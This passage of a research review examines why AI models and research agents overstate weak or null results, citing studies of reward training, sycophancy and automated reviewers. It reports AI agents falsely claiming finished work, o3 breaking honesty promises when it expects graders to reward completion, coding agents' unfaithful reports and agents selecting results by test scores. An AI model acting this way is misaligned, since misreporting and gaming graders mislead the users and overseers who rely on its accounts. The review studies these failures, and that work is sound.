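Researchers noticed early on that reward training changed models' tone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers, then had the models finish sentences about people of different races and religions. The completions were much more positive than those of models without the reward training. The measure was crude, since the automatic sentiment classifier gave a score near zero to a civil sentence about an atheist's ethics. The same training also improved the larger models' results on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, so a model can evidently become more positive and more truthful at once. The researchers had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, which may partly explain the gain in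 truthfulness.

Confidence is separate from cheerfulness. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of training. The versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt, while the earlier versions did the opposite. To find out why, they used an open reward model to score common ways to begin an answer. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

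The human raters whose choices trained that reward model showed the same bias against hedging, though a much weaker one. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so raters did not favor certainty for its own sake.

Raters' dislike of doubt is not enough to produce positive-result framing. In the sleep-app trial, it would lower the reward for the honest remark that better morning alertness "may be due to chance". But it would favour "The app does not improve sleep" just as much as "The app improves sleep", and neither follows from the data. Nor would it explain why spin is full of soft words like "encouraging" and "promising". For rewards to produce optimism and not just overconfidence, raters must also like good news or like being told what they already hope is true.

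There is good evidence that rewarding users' approval makes a chatbot's tone more positive. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji from users. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to that prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and tested them with real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the model began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" when the developers optimized too strongly for hearts.

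Only the weight differed, so the reward must have caused the change, which most studies in this area can't show. But users gave hearts mainly in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and a cheerful goodnight message is very different from a misreported primary outcome.

Sycophancy is more relevant here, since people who ask for help writing up a trial usually hope that it worked. Shapira and colleagues found that some reward models scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, and that this difference in scores predicted the direction in which optimisation changed behaviour. It is plausible that a model trained to agree with mistaken users would also flatter a disappointed researcher, but they did not test this, as their prompts were general questions rather than trial results.

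### Graders that see success where there is none

When a model is trained to do tasks, the grader is often a program that checks only the outcome, not the model's report of it. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training environment where an agent had to deliver audio clips and give an accurate account of the delivery. In two recorded attempts, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool blocked it. The agent then replied truthfully in one attempt and falsely claimed that the job was done in the other. In both attempts, it later obtained permission, delivered the clips and received full reward.

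In the formula, equal rewards multiply the odds by 1, so this environment would make the false claim neither more nor less common. Training would favour false claims only if they sometimes earned more than honest ones, as they would if a grader relied on the report to decide whether the work had succeeded.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a safety document published with the model, says that deception may come from deceptive text in pretraining or from reinforcement learning that gives a high reward to attempts that trick a fallible grader. It also reports that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

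In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since tested how much o3's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what graders reward. They used saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, because stating the grader's preferences in the prompt might have alerted the model that it was being tested. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

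| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, graders said to reward completion | Broke the promise, graders said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Compared with the earlier version, the late version was more dishonest when it had learned that completion is rewarded and more honest when it had learned that honesty is rewarded. In separate tests on harmless coding-style choices, graders' supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training, while the relative influence of users and company leadership changed comparatively little.

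This is the best causal evidence for the reward account, but it comes from one training run, without the safety training that a released model would get, and concerns a broken promise in a coding task. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a model writing the discussion section for a null result. Still, a model that had learned to expect credit for successful-looking studies would have an obvious way to earn it, by framing the null result as a positive one.

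Released models often present unfinished work as finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' capacity, and nothing in the prompts encouraged cheating. The researchers used the record of each run to check which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had left at least one unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

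Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could have produced this. Graders may have been unable to tell a finished job from a confident account of one, so admitting a gap reduced the reward. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always finished them, so their claims of completion were always true and they never learned to distinguish claiming completion from achieving it. Either explanation would fit the results, but the experiment didn't test for a cause, as the researchers say.

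Others blame rewards on the basis of their experience with agents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that skipped the hard parts of large projects and handed in long lists of accomplishments. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded leaving out whatever might visibly fail. When he asked the agents directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that rewards were the cause. A model that imitates people would also have learned to be franker when answering a direct question than when writing a progress report. Trehan and Chopra (January 2026) also attribute their research agents' overclaiming to reward training, but they didn't test that explanation.

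### Automated reviewers as a filter

A pipeline can favour optimistic papers without changing the model if it produces several drafts and keeps the one that a reviewer scores highest. Suppose a model spins one draft in five and the reviewer always scores a spun draft above an honest one. If the pipeline produces four drafts, it will submit a spun one 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). With eight drafts, it will do so 83% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that this kind of selection amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers, much as reward training does.

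Some research systems work on a similar principle but revise one paper repeatedly. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), one agent drafts a paper and another reviews it. If the score falls below a threshold such as 8, the system runs extra experiments, revises the "narrative claims" along with the tables, and submits the paper for another review. The extra experiments could improve the paper, but rewording the claims could either improve it or just make it more appealing.

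Scores from the reviewer that guides the revisions can't show whether a paper improved or was only fitted to that reviewer, so a second reviewer helps. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports on 30 papers that an agent revised in response to an automated reviewer. That reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points from the original to the best revision, while an outside reviewer's rose by 0.65, about half as much. Some of the difference may come from changes that suited the first reviewer without improving the paper. The outside reviewer is also automated and could share some of the first one's biases.

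The most direct test of whether these AI reviewers give bigger claims higher scores is very small. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) inserted exaggerated statements into a single paper and had a language model score each version five times. The average rose from 85.8 to 88.4. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) used a broader sample but tested a less specific change, a single automated rewrite of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The rewrite raised scores more often than it lowered them for every AI reviewer tested. Wording can evidently change the score, but the cause could be better organisation or a familiar machine-written style rather than stronger claims.

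Automated reviewers do seem to prefer machine-written prose. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they scored papers by language models 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched papers by people. Among the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine's in 33.3%. Choosing those pairs made disagreement between the human judges and automated reviewers more likely, so the percentages would probably not hold for the whole set.

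*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives a small example of how selecting by score could reduce accuracy. The developers of the system it describes chose a draft that scored 6 over drafts of the same paper that scored 6.25 and 6.50, after reading the higher-scoring drafts and finding more invented numbers and claims in them. An automatic filter that selected by score would have submitted one of the higher-scoring drafts.

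However, reviewers catch some overclaiming. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims against its evidence before submission. An automated reviewer accepted six of its 15 papers, compared with two of 15 for the best rival system. The main problem in the rejected papers was claims that contradicted their own data, such as "sub-millisecond latency" above a table that gave 7.9 milliseconds. The systems differed in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole advantage. A reviewer that penalises contradictions also will not necessarily penalise spin, because spin usually doesn't contradict the data.

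Outsiders can rarely reconstruct how a pipeline arrived at its final draft. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that code was available for 83%, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The reviewer is also a language model that learned from published papers, which again connects the two accounts. Lee suggests testing whether automated reviewers find more errors and give less undeserved praise when their prompts include examples of failed research. If they do, the literature would be influencing the scores as well as the drafts. A pipeline could then reward positive framing without any of its developers intending it.

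### Predictions of the reward account

If rewards are the main cause, positive-result framing should grow during post-training, and most during stages that use fallible graders. The growing influence of graders in o3's training fits this prediction. If the framing were at least as common before reward training as after it, that would count against this explanation.

Framing should also differ between developers, because they use different graders even where their pretraining text overlaps. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, 90–96% of incomplete reviews by OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models were misleading, compared with 59–83% for Anthropic's three Claude models. Whenever Claude Opus 5 failed to mention a gap, it also claimed a complete review, whereas Grok-4.6 rarely made that false claim and usually just left the gap unmentioned. These differences can't be attributed to rewards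 alone, because each developer's models ran in that developer's own software and the researchers had designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

If training on rewards produces the framing, the framing should also follow what the user seems to want. If the app's manufacturer and a sceptical health insurer both asked for a summary of the sleep trial, a model trained to please would play up morning alertness for the manufacturer and dismiss the whole trial for the insurer. A model that only imitated journal abstracts should favour the app in both summaries, provided that the requests called for the same kind of document. Publication bias would therefore not easily explain a negative slant for users who hope for bad news.

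Finally, overstatement should also appear in reports that have no scientific literature to imitate, such as an agent's summary of its coding work, and it does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case from the wider collection, an agent said its fix would create any missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command that would have created a table.

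Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated success. The share may be lower in coding reports generally, since users are more likely to notice a fix that doesn't work than a misquoted log. The researchers mention rewards as a possible cause but did not test this. Agents could also have learned to overstate success from human examples, since programmers have long written release notes announcing fixes that didn't work, and base models are trained on many release notes.

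## Do models expect studies to succeed and take positive framing at face value?

If a model has absorbed an expectation of success from the literature, that should affect how it judges proposed designs, suggests hypotheses and forecasts experimental results, not only how it writes up findings. How a model reads papers also matters, because one that takes an abstract's overly positive framing at face value will repeat it, whatever result the model expected beforehand.

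### Approving weak proposals

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked 12 models whether research proposals were methodologically sound. From 35,209 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2022 and 2026, they kept those whose reviewers had agreed closely about soundness and dropped those with middling scores. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro reduce each paper to a proposal, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments in nearly the original words and leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 weak according to the reviewers' scores.

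On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues prompted the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 20% for weak proposals and 36% for sound ones.

| Model | Standard prompt: sound approved | Standard prompt: weak approved | Strict prompt: sound approved | Strict prompt: weak approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
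| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 72% | 66% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 74% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 98% | 76% | 61% |
| Average of all 12 | 92% | 74% | 36% | 20% |

The average gap between the approval rates for sound and weak proposals was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. The strict prompt made models reject proposals more often but did not, on average, make them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. An inherited expectation of success could explain why a model approves a proposal when it is uncertain, but not why it is uncertain so often.

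The averages cover big differences between models, though, and any bias they share is much weaker in some than in others. Claude Opus 4.6 separated the proposals better under the strict prompt, which suggests that its usual standard was too lenient. GPT-5.4 made errors in both directions under the standard prompt, then rejected every proposal under the strict one.

The labels could also be wrong, because ICLR's reviewers had read whole papers and may have marked some designs down for disappointing results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound, the same rate as with the reviewers' labels for that subset. The published scores imply that the researchers judged roughly three-quarters of the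 327 proposals unsound, so they were a demanding panel. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the comparison doesn't show how often two experts would have agreed.

Models do notice glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. Looking up related literature was of limited help. A retrieval system built to evaluate research ideas still approved about two-thirds of the weak proposals after the researchers raised its pass mark.

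Publication bias is one possible cause of this leniency, but the link is weak because a study can be well designed without getting a positive result, or get one despite poor design. The proposals also kept wording meant to persuade reviewers, so a model that took it at face value would approve too many of them even if it had no expectation about how often studies succeed. Reward-based training could also have made models agreeable, although the base and tuned versions of one Qwen model behaved similarly here.

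A much broader survey found the same leniency outside machine learning. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models suggest hypotheses based on recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses. Three AI judges, from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, did the same rating task. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges placed almost everything in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores widened the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

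None of the judges' ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure. The judges may have kept their scores in a narrow range because they couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones. That doesn't explain why the scores bunched above the middle. A habit of giving pleasant feedback would explain this at least as well as publication bias would.

### Proposing that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues also counted how often models predict that there will be no effect. They gave 26 models the background and open question from each preprint, without its hypotheses, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the preprint had stated. They counted only substantive nulls, in which the researcher expects no effect, and excluded the formal "no difference" hypothesis that accompanies every significance test.

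Authors proposed such a null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. In one example, social scientists predicted that changing the political mix of people's feeds for six months would not alter their dislike of the other party, because party identity is too stable. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce the dislike, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were.

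The models could propose nulls, but they rarely did. When asked why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies, Google's small Gemma 3 12B suggested that the bacteria have no effect once the flies absorb equal nutrition. Such answers remained rare when the researchers supplied whole introductions instead of short summaries, and when they used research systems that could search the web. The gap between authors and models also appeared with journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint version. Authors predicted a null in about 1% of these cases, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

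Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one cause, since models see few null results in training. But their 0.8% rate for null hypotheses already comes from the scientific literature, so a model that imitated the literature faithfully should propose nulls about that often. Something must make nulls rarer in the models' proposals than in the literature. Favoring probable text could have this effect, because a kind of hypothesis that appears in one paper out of 125 will seldom be the most probable continuation. Post-training could also contribute. The tuned versions of two small models proposed far fewer nulls than their base versions, but in a third pair the tuned model proposed slightly more.

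The scientists also had information that the models lacked. Some had preliminary data, and researchers sometimes write their hypotheses after seeing the results, so a few of the scientists' predictions of no effect may be findings. A fairer comparison would use hypotheses that scientists registered before running the study.

The hypotheses a model suggests may also differ from the results it would predict. A scientist may propose ten interesting effects while expecting eight to fail, and a model asked for hypotheses could reasonably offer the interesting ones too. To find out what a model expects, researchers have to ask it for a forecast.

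### Forecasting what an experiment will find

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants get a forecast indirectly. They describe a person and an experimental condition, the model answers as that person might, and many such answers together predict the experiment's outcome. In the replication work mentioned earlier, Cui and colleagues did this for 156 randomly selected studies from psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

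Each figure is the highest among the models tested, and the two may come from different models. Even so, if a simulated experiment comes out significant about as often when people showed no effect as when they showed one, a significant result is little help in predicting how people will behave.

This looks like an effect of publication bias, but simulated people may simply vary less than real ones. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference is only 0.7 times its standard error, which is far from significant. If simulated participants reproduce the same difference with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is 2.8, which is clearly significant. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect real effects, in which case the models' significant results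 were correct.

The size of the exaggeration depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* reports a newer test based on data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. Only some of them saw an AI-generated credibility label next to each headline. The table gives the effect of the labels as partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that the labels explain after excluding variation explained by other measured factors.

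| Who gave the ratings | Share of variation due to the labels |
|---|---|
| People | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2's effect was close to the human one, whereas the small Llama model's was far larger. If a biased literature were enough to inflate effects, it should have inflated GPT-5.2's too. Llama may simply have responded to the most obvious cue in the prompt. But the labels had a small effect on people, so this experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 would produce an effect where people show none.

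Igoe and colleagues found, as described earlier, that models gave biological hypotheses probabilities that were too low on average. This is the clearest evidence against a general expectation of success. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the test supported the hypothesis, 0 if not), so lower is better. Half the hypotheses in the benchmark were true, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

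Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that. Yet given one true and one false hypothesis, each model would rate the true one higher about three times in four. Their probabilities were useful for ranking hypotheses but poorly calibrated.

The source data support the earlier suggestion that the balanced design explains much of this. In the drug experiments behind the benchmark, about 9% of measurements show a significant change in a gene's activity, and a hypothesis must also name the right direction to be correct. In the gene-knockout experiments, 9.7% of the tested combinations show that a cancer cell line depends on the gene.

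These rates are far below the benchmark's 50%. Raising the share of true hypotheses from 9% to 50% multiplies the odds that any given one is true by about ten. A forecaster who correctly gave a hypothesis a 30% chance in the natural mix would have to give it 81% in the balanced one on the same evidence, solely because of how the researchers chose the questions.

Two details leave this explanation incomplete. The benchmark's third part draws on a catalogue of published links between genetic variants and traits, which contains many positive results and few negative ones. A forecaster guided by the catalogue should be too optimistic about that part, and an average across all three parts could hide this. Igoe and colleagues also told the models to start from a probability of 50%, which improved calibration only modestly and made the ranking worse. If a low starting rate were the whole problem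 and the models could follow the instruction, it should have helped more. But Gupta and colleagues found that telling base models a coin's true bias barely changed their predictions, so the forecasting models may also have failed to use what they were told.

Whatever caused the pessimism, a model that gave every hypothesis a 90% chance of success because 90% of papers report success would have given estimates that were far too high on this test. A narrower version of the corpus-imitation account is more plausible. Large screening datasets include null results as well as positive ones, so models could learn that most drugs do not affect most genes while still expecting the main hypothesis of a psychology paper to succeed.

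Clinical trials would be a good test of that narrower version, because registries list trials that never led to a paper. Lee proposes taking 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov and giving models only what was known at the start: the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success, and researchers would compare the estimates with the results. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of trials that failed.

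The proposed comparison needs more care, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look optimistic if one examines only the failed trials. If 40 out of 100 trials succeed and a forecaster gives each trial a 40% chance, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the average forecast for the 60 failures is still 40%. A better check is whether the average forecast across all trials exceeds the share that succeeded. Lee also plans to measure how well models rank the trials, but ranking can't detect optimism, because adding ten points to every forecast leaves the order unchanged. The biology benchmark shows how far ranking ability and calibration can diverge.

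Training data may also include the outcomes of completed trials, a problem that could be avoided by using trials that reported after a model's training data ended. Even then, a finding of optimism would not identify publication bias as the cause. The optimism could also come from the registry entries, which are written by people who hope their trial will work, or from post-training, which might make a model less likely to give low odds. Lee's second experiment would get a little closer by giving models related trials that all succeeded and checking whether the forecasts get worse. That would show that skewed examples in a prompt can distort a forecast, but not that skewed training text has already done so.

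### Believing what an abstract concludes

When a model reads a finished paper, forecasts matter less, and the danger is that it accepts a favourable account of a null result. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Caught in the Web of Words* with 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had missed their primary outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and researchers had rewritten the other to remove it. Both versions hid the treatment names, so models could not rely on a drug's reputation.

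One pair of abstracts described a trial comparing two treatments for advanced breast cancer. Both reported that the difference in time before the disease progressed was not significant (p = 0.43). The spun version called the new treatment at least as effective as the old one and recommended it as another option, while the neutral version concluded that the new treatment was not more effective.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and seven models specialised for medicine. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, clinicians and cancer researchers had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the spun version. All 22 models showed a larger difference.

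When the researchers asked models directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 97% of the time and the average model 67%, where guessing would give 50%. But when rating the treatment, even the models that scored above 80% were swayed by spin more than the human experts were. Similarly, the agents in the previous section admitted to skipping work when asked but not in their reports.

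The spin also remained when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and they gave scores 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had been spun. These raters were susceptible to spin, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a patient would be misled, but the difference in scores must have come from the summaries.

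Publication bias is not needed to explain any of these results, because a model that trusted whatever an author concluded would behave the same way even if it had learned from an unbiased literature. Some of the difference may also be justified, because the neutral versions sometimes contained extra facts. For example, the rewritten breast-cancer abstract added death rates and a second measure on which the treatments did not differ. However, the human experts read the same pairs and changed their ratings less.

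Testing models on abstracts that undersell a successful trial could separate trust in authors' wording from a bias toward positive results. A model that takes all framing at face value should rate the treatment lower, by about as much as positive spin raises its ratings. If negative framing had much less effect than positive framing, that would point to a learned bias. Yun and colleagues compared only positive spin with neutral text, so their results fit either explanation.

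### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also overstate a study by dropping its limits. For example, it might turn "patients in this trial slept longer", which describes one group at one time, into "the app improves sleep", which appears to apply to everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people, used the present tense or recommended an action. Overall, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract. When models summarized full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times those for expert-written summaries of the same articles.

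Asking for accuracy did not help. Across the abstracts, a prompt that told models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary. The results for ChatGPT-4o on 100 medical abstracts were especially poor:

| Text | Share with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Summaries, simple request | 65% |
| Summaries, request to work step by step | 75% |
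| Summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies | 80% |

The increase was smaller for some other models. GPT-4 Turbo went from 70.5% to 75.5% across a larger set of 200 abstracts. The request may have backfired because models treated it as a call to sound authoritative, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test the mechanism.

A broad conclusion can be positive or negative. "The app does not improve sleep" is as broad as "the app improves sleep" and would count the same way. These results are therefore better evidence that models drop qualifications than that they favour success. The two habits are worse together, because a spun conclusion becomes plainly false when a model drops the remaining caveats.

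The differences between models also suggest that the literature is not the only cause. Summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated odds were more than double those of the abstracts and narrowly missed significance. Llama 3.3 70B's odds were 39 times those of the abstracts. Developers pretrain on overlapping text, so differences this large probably come partly from later training, though the choice of pretraining data could also contribute.

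The odds of a broad conclusion also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most probable word, the odds were 76% lower than at 0.7. This is evidence against the idea that favouring probable words amplifies the literature's habits. It may amplify spin, where many authors write the same flattering phrases, but overgeneralisation was less likely when models favoured probable words.

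The models in both summary studies are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest ones in March 2025 and found that newer models generally did worse than older ones, but that trend may not have continued. One result from a current model is more reassuring. Bao and colleagues had noticed that the share of abstracts in medicine and social science with no null statement had been rising since late 2022, after falling for years. To see whether AI editing alone could explain the rise, they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to polish 100,000 preprint abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The proportion of null statements did not change.

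So a current model can edit an abstract without deleting its null results, at least when told to preserve the content. The count doesn't show whether the editing softened those results or made the positive findings more prominent. The abstracts also came from a preprint server dominated by computing and mathematics, where authors rarely test hypotheses the way medical researchers do. Polishing a finished abstract is also easier than deciding what to conclude from disappointing results.

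## What do AI research agents write when their results are null or weak?

Many of the experiments that research agents run fail, so the agents often have to decide what to conclude from disappointing results. Several groups have given agents whole research projects and then compared the finished papers with the logs, code and data behind them. Nobody told these agents what result to find. In three of the audits, agents overstated weak results or selected flattering ones. In the fourth, they dropped their most attractive claims and wrote negative papers, but those papers also had problems.

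### Four attempts at a machine-learning paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, ran four machine-learning ideas through a chain of six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the four projects failed, but the agents kept reporting success. They described degenerate outputs as successful validation of the hypothesis, such as an average error of exactly zero, which normally points to a bug. In its drafts, Claude Code called the work "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the experimental results.

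Some of this happened because the agent that evaluated each experiment tended to read the previous stage's summary report instead of the raw logs. If the summary left out a failure, the evaluating agent could repeat the omission without adding any positive framing of its own.

The agents did catch some failures. One project compared a new planning method with a standard one in a simple game, and both methods avoided every catastrophe, so the comparison could not show that either was better. The evaluating agent wrote that "the experiment failed to test the hypothesis in a meaningful performance regime". It also pointed out that the code no longer contained the algorithm named in the plan.

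The one project that reached publication reported a negative result. It tested whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot could reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. The method worked poorly because it treats consistency as a sign of safety, and well-trained models refuse in the same stock phrases each time. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper, and its reviewers praised the negative finding. However, people chose which ideas to pursue and used a round of editing to tone down optimistic claims.

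Trehan and Chopra describe their observations but give no counts. Their four projects show that agents sometimes claim success when an experiment has failed, but are too few to show how often this happens.

### Eight models on a hundred tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 100 published papers into tasks that gave the background and the open question but withheld the findings. Eight models attempted each task once, with a four-hour limit, for a total of 800 runs. A judging agent built on Claude Opus 5 then checked each report against the run's files for 45 kinds of fault. It found overclaiming in 625 of the 800 runs (78%) and omission of critical limitations in 498 (62%).

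The researchers define overclaiming as exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two systems for detecting objects in images. The standard system scored 0.015 and the modified one 0.15. A usable detector scores well above 0.5, so neither worked, but the model reported a "9.8× improvement".

| Model (100 runs each) | Overclaiming | Omitted limitations | Invented results |
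|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88 | 79 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 60 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 81 | 63 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80 | 62 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 70 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 52 | 29 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72 | 55 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69 | 57 | 6 |

How often models invented results varied twelvefold, but overclaiming was common in all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made up a number but had the second-highest overclaiming count.

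On 50 runs that three experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts confirmed 85% of the faults it marked, and it found 81% of the faults they marked. If those rates held for overclaiming, false alarms and misses would roughly cancel, and the true count would be about 660. But Fei and colleagues report agreement only for all faults together, and judging whether a claim is exaggerated is more subjective than checking whether a number matches a log.

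The judge also had to meet a quota: a checking program normally rejected any audit that listed fewer than 28 problems in total or fewer than three in the section on writing, and the next attempt had to list at least five more than the last. Only four of the 45 faults concern writing: overclaiming, omitted limitations, claims that nobody can trace to the code, and fabricated methods or citations. The average run had 2.4 of these four marked as established and another 0.5 as partial, which together come close to the writing section's minimum of three. The quota did not dictate these counts, because the labels came from a second pass that could decline to apply any of them, but the counts might have been lower without it.

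The counts also do not measure positive-result framing, because agents overstated failures too. MiniMax M3 tried to reproduce a vision system for a robot that picks objects out of bins. It shrank the images drastically and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of the original 139. The system then failed on every bin, and the agent declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form", although the original method succeeds 82–91% of the time. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had generated, although an earlier, easier version of the data had allowed 100%. Fei and colleagues do not say how many of the 625 overclaims exaggerated successes and how many exaggerated failures.

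The most common fault, found in 660 runs, was that an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. The simple model had 22.4% less error, but the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its self-review that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

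The instructions may have contributed to this. Agents had to record a conclusion as soon as they had a first result, then write the report, and finally append a sceptical review. The instructions included a note to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak, but the review step required only criticism, not a revision.

### Selecting which results to report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for selective reporting. Both run a series of experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to report. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

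Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method by their validation scores, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five attempts from a system's logs that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second set by reversing only the test scores, so that the attempt with the best validation score had the worst test score. A scoring step that did not use test results would select the same attempt from both sets. In both systems, the scoring step systematically favoured attempts with strong test results, even when their training or validation results were weak.

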